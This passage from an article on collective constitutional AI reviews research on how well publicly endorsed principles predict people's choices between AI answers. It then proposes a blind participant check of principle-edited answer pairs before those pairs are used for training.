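Their surveys are more informative about what an endorsement means. They compared their list of ten principles with a list produced by Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that infers principles from choices without reasons. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the new one. But when another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, personal agreement on a five-point scale averaged 4.57 for the older method's principles and 4.44 for the new ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

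Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles. The high ratings suggest another reason. Almost any sensible principle gets strong agreement on its own, which leaves little room for one to be rated above another. Agreement with "The AI should say when it is unsure" is therefore weak evidence about what people would choose when admitting uncertainty makes an answer less definite or less reassuring. The researchers treat their principles as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them.

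### How well principles predict choices

If short principles capture what people want, a model that applies them should reproduce people's choices. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three datasets of human preferences. Six language models each inferred principles from part of the data. The researchers selected 30 principles for each model on each dataset, then used them to predict choices in the rest of the data.

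With principles from the standard method, a judge that read the whole list predicted 64.5% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Refining the principles raised this to 65.5%. A majority vote among the standard principles predicted 60.7% and agreed with the judge on only 73.4% of pairs. The list doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between principles, so the result depends partly on how the list is applied.

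The more important finding for edited pairs is that models disagree about which answer a single principle favours. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on the favoured answer 72 to 73% of the time. When a single model judged the same pairs again, it matched its earlier judgement 80.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore noise, but some comes from interpreting the same words differently.

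These figures probably overstate the problem for minimal edits. The answers in the three datasets differ in many ways, and the principles came from a model's guesses about the data, not from a public vote. It should be easier to tell which of the two accounting answers admits doubt. A 65% success rate at predicting overall choices also doesn't mean that 35% of edited pairs are mislabeled, because people choose answers for many reasons besides any one principle.

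The results complicate using a second model as a check. If the reviser applies a principle as requiring hedging and the judge applies it as requiring withholding, the judge may reject a good edit. Clifford and colleagues recommend finding labels that change with the model or method and having people examine them before training.

### Labels from instructions or from people

Labelling by instruction has three advantages. It takes no work beyond the edit itself. It applies the same rule to every pair, so the labels don't depend on a rater's mood or taste. And a developer can trace each label to one public statement and its votes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a related case for Constitutional AI, arguing that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

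The reviser's consistency is also the main danger. Unrelated mistakes by individual raters tend to average out with more data. But if the reviser interprets "say when it is unsure" as "add a disclaimer", every pair contains the same mistake, and training on more pairs reinforces it. The mistake would not show in the record linking each label to a statement.

Participants are the best authority on what they meant, so a developer could ask them to judge the pairs instead. That would test the assumption that supporters of the statement want this answer, which no judge can settle. It would cost much more, and the verdicts would need interpretation. A person may endorse candour about uncertainty and still pick the unhedged accounting answer. The hedge could have been badly written, the person could care more about reassurance in this case, or they could have chosen on impulse and would change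 their mind if reminded of the principle. Treating every such choice as a correction would bring back the ambiguity that edited pairs are supposed to remove.

### A blind check by participants

A developer can keep the cheap labels and have participants check a random sample. Each participant would see the prompt and both answers in random order, without learning which one is the edit or which one has the preferred label. They would answer two questions:

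1. Which answer would you want the AI to give?
2. Here is a statement about how an AI should answer. Which answer does what it asks?

The statement should appear only with the second question so that it doesn't influence the first. Both questions need four options: either answer, "both" and "neither". The combinations point to different problems:

| Follows the statement | Wanted from the AI | Likely explanation |
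|---|---|---|
| Complying side | Complying side | The label is right |
| Complying side | Other side | People value something else more here, or a collateral change put them off |
| Complying side | Both or neither | The principle makes little difference here, or both answers share another fault |
| Both | Any answer | The contrast is too weak, or the other side already complied |
| Neither | Any answer | The edit failed, or the reviser read the statement differently |
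| Other side | Any answer | The label may be reversed |

A forced choice would hide most of this. Suppose that 40% of participants want the complying answer, 20% want the non-complying one, 30% accept both and 10% reject both. If those without a preference had to choose and split evenly, the result would be 60 to 40. The public would look divided, although only 20% wanted the non-complying answer. Polis has a "Pass / Unsure" option, and Clifford and colleagues let their models vote "not applicable", so letting participants accept or reject both answers would not be very different from existing practice.

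The sample doesn't have to be huge. If participants confirm 80 of 100 random pairs for a principle, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Checking 100 pairs for each of 75 principles, with three people per pair, takes 22,500 judgements. The participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* cast 38,252 votes, so the number is realistic, although reading two answers takes longer than reading one sentence. A developer with less money could start with the principles that different models interpret differently.

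The developer should report the judgments of people who supported the statement separately from those of everyone else. If supporters reject the edited answers, the edits probably misrepresent them. If only opponents reject the answers, the result mostly reflects the original disagreement over the statement.

Violating edits would be especially useful in such a sample because they let participants see what they would lose if the chatbot ignored a principle. *Beyond Preferences* points out that people rarely mention a principle that the chatbot already follows, because they never see it broken. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 annotations, compared with 11.5% of the PRISM statements, which people wrote without looking at any answers.

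The organisers can use the same exercise to settle on a reading before the reviser edits thousands of answers. For the principle about uncertainty, participants could compare the hedged accounting answer with the one that declines to guess, and say which is closer to what they meant. If most supporters choose the hedged answer, the developer can add that reading to the reviser's instructions. If supporters split evenly, no single instruction will represent them all, and the organisers should put the two readings to a vote as separate statements.
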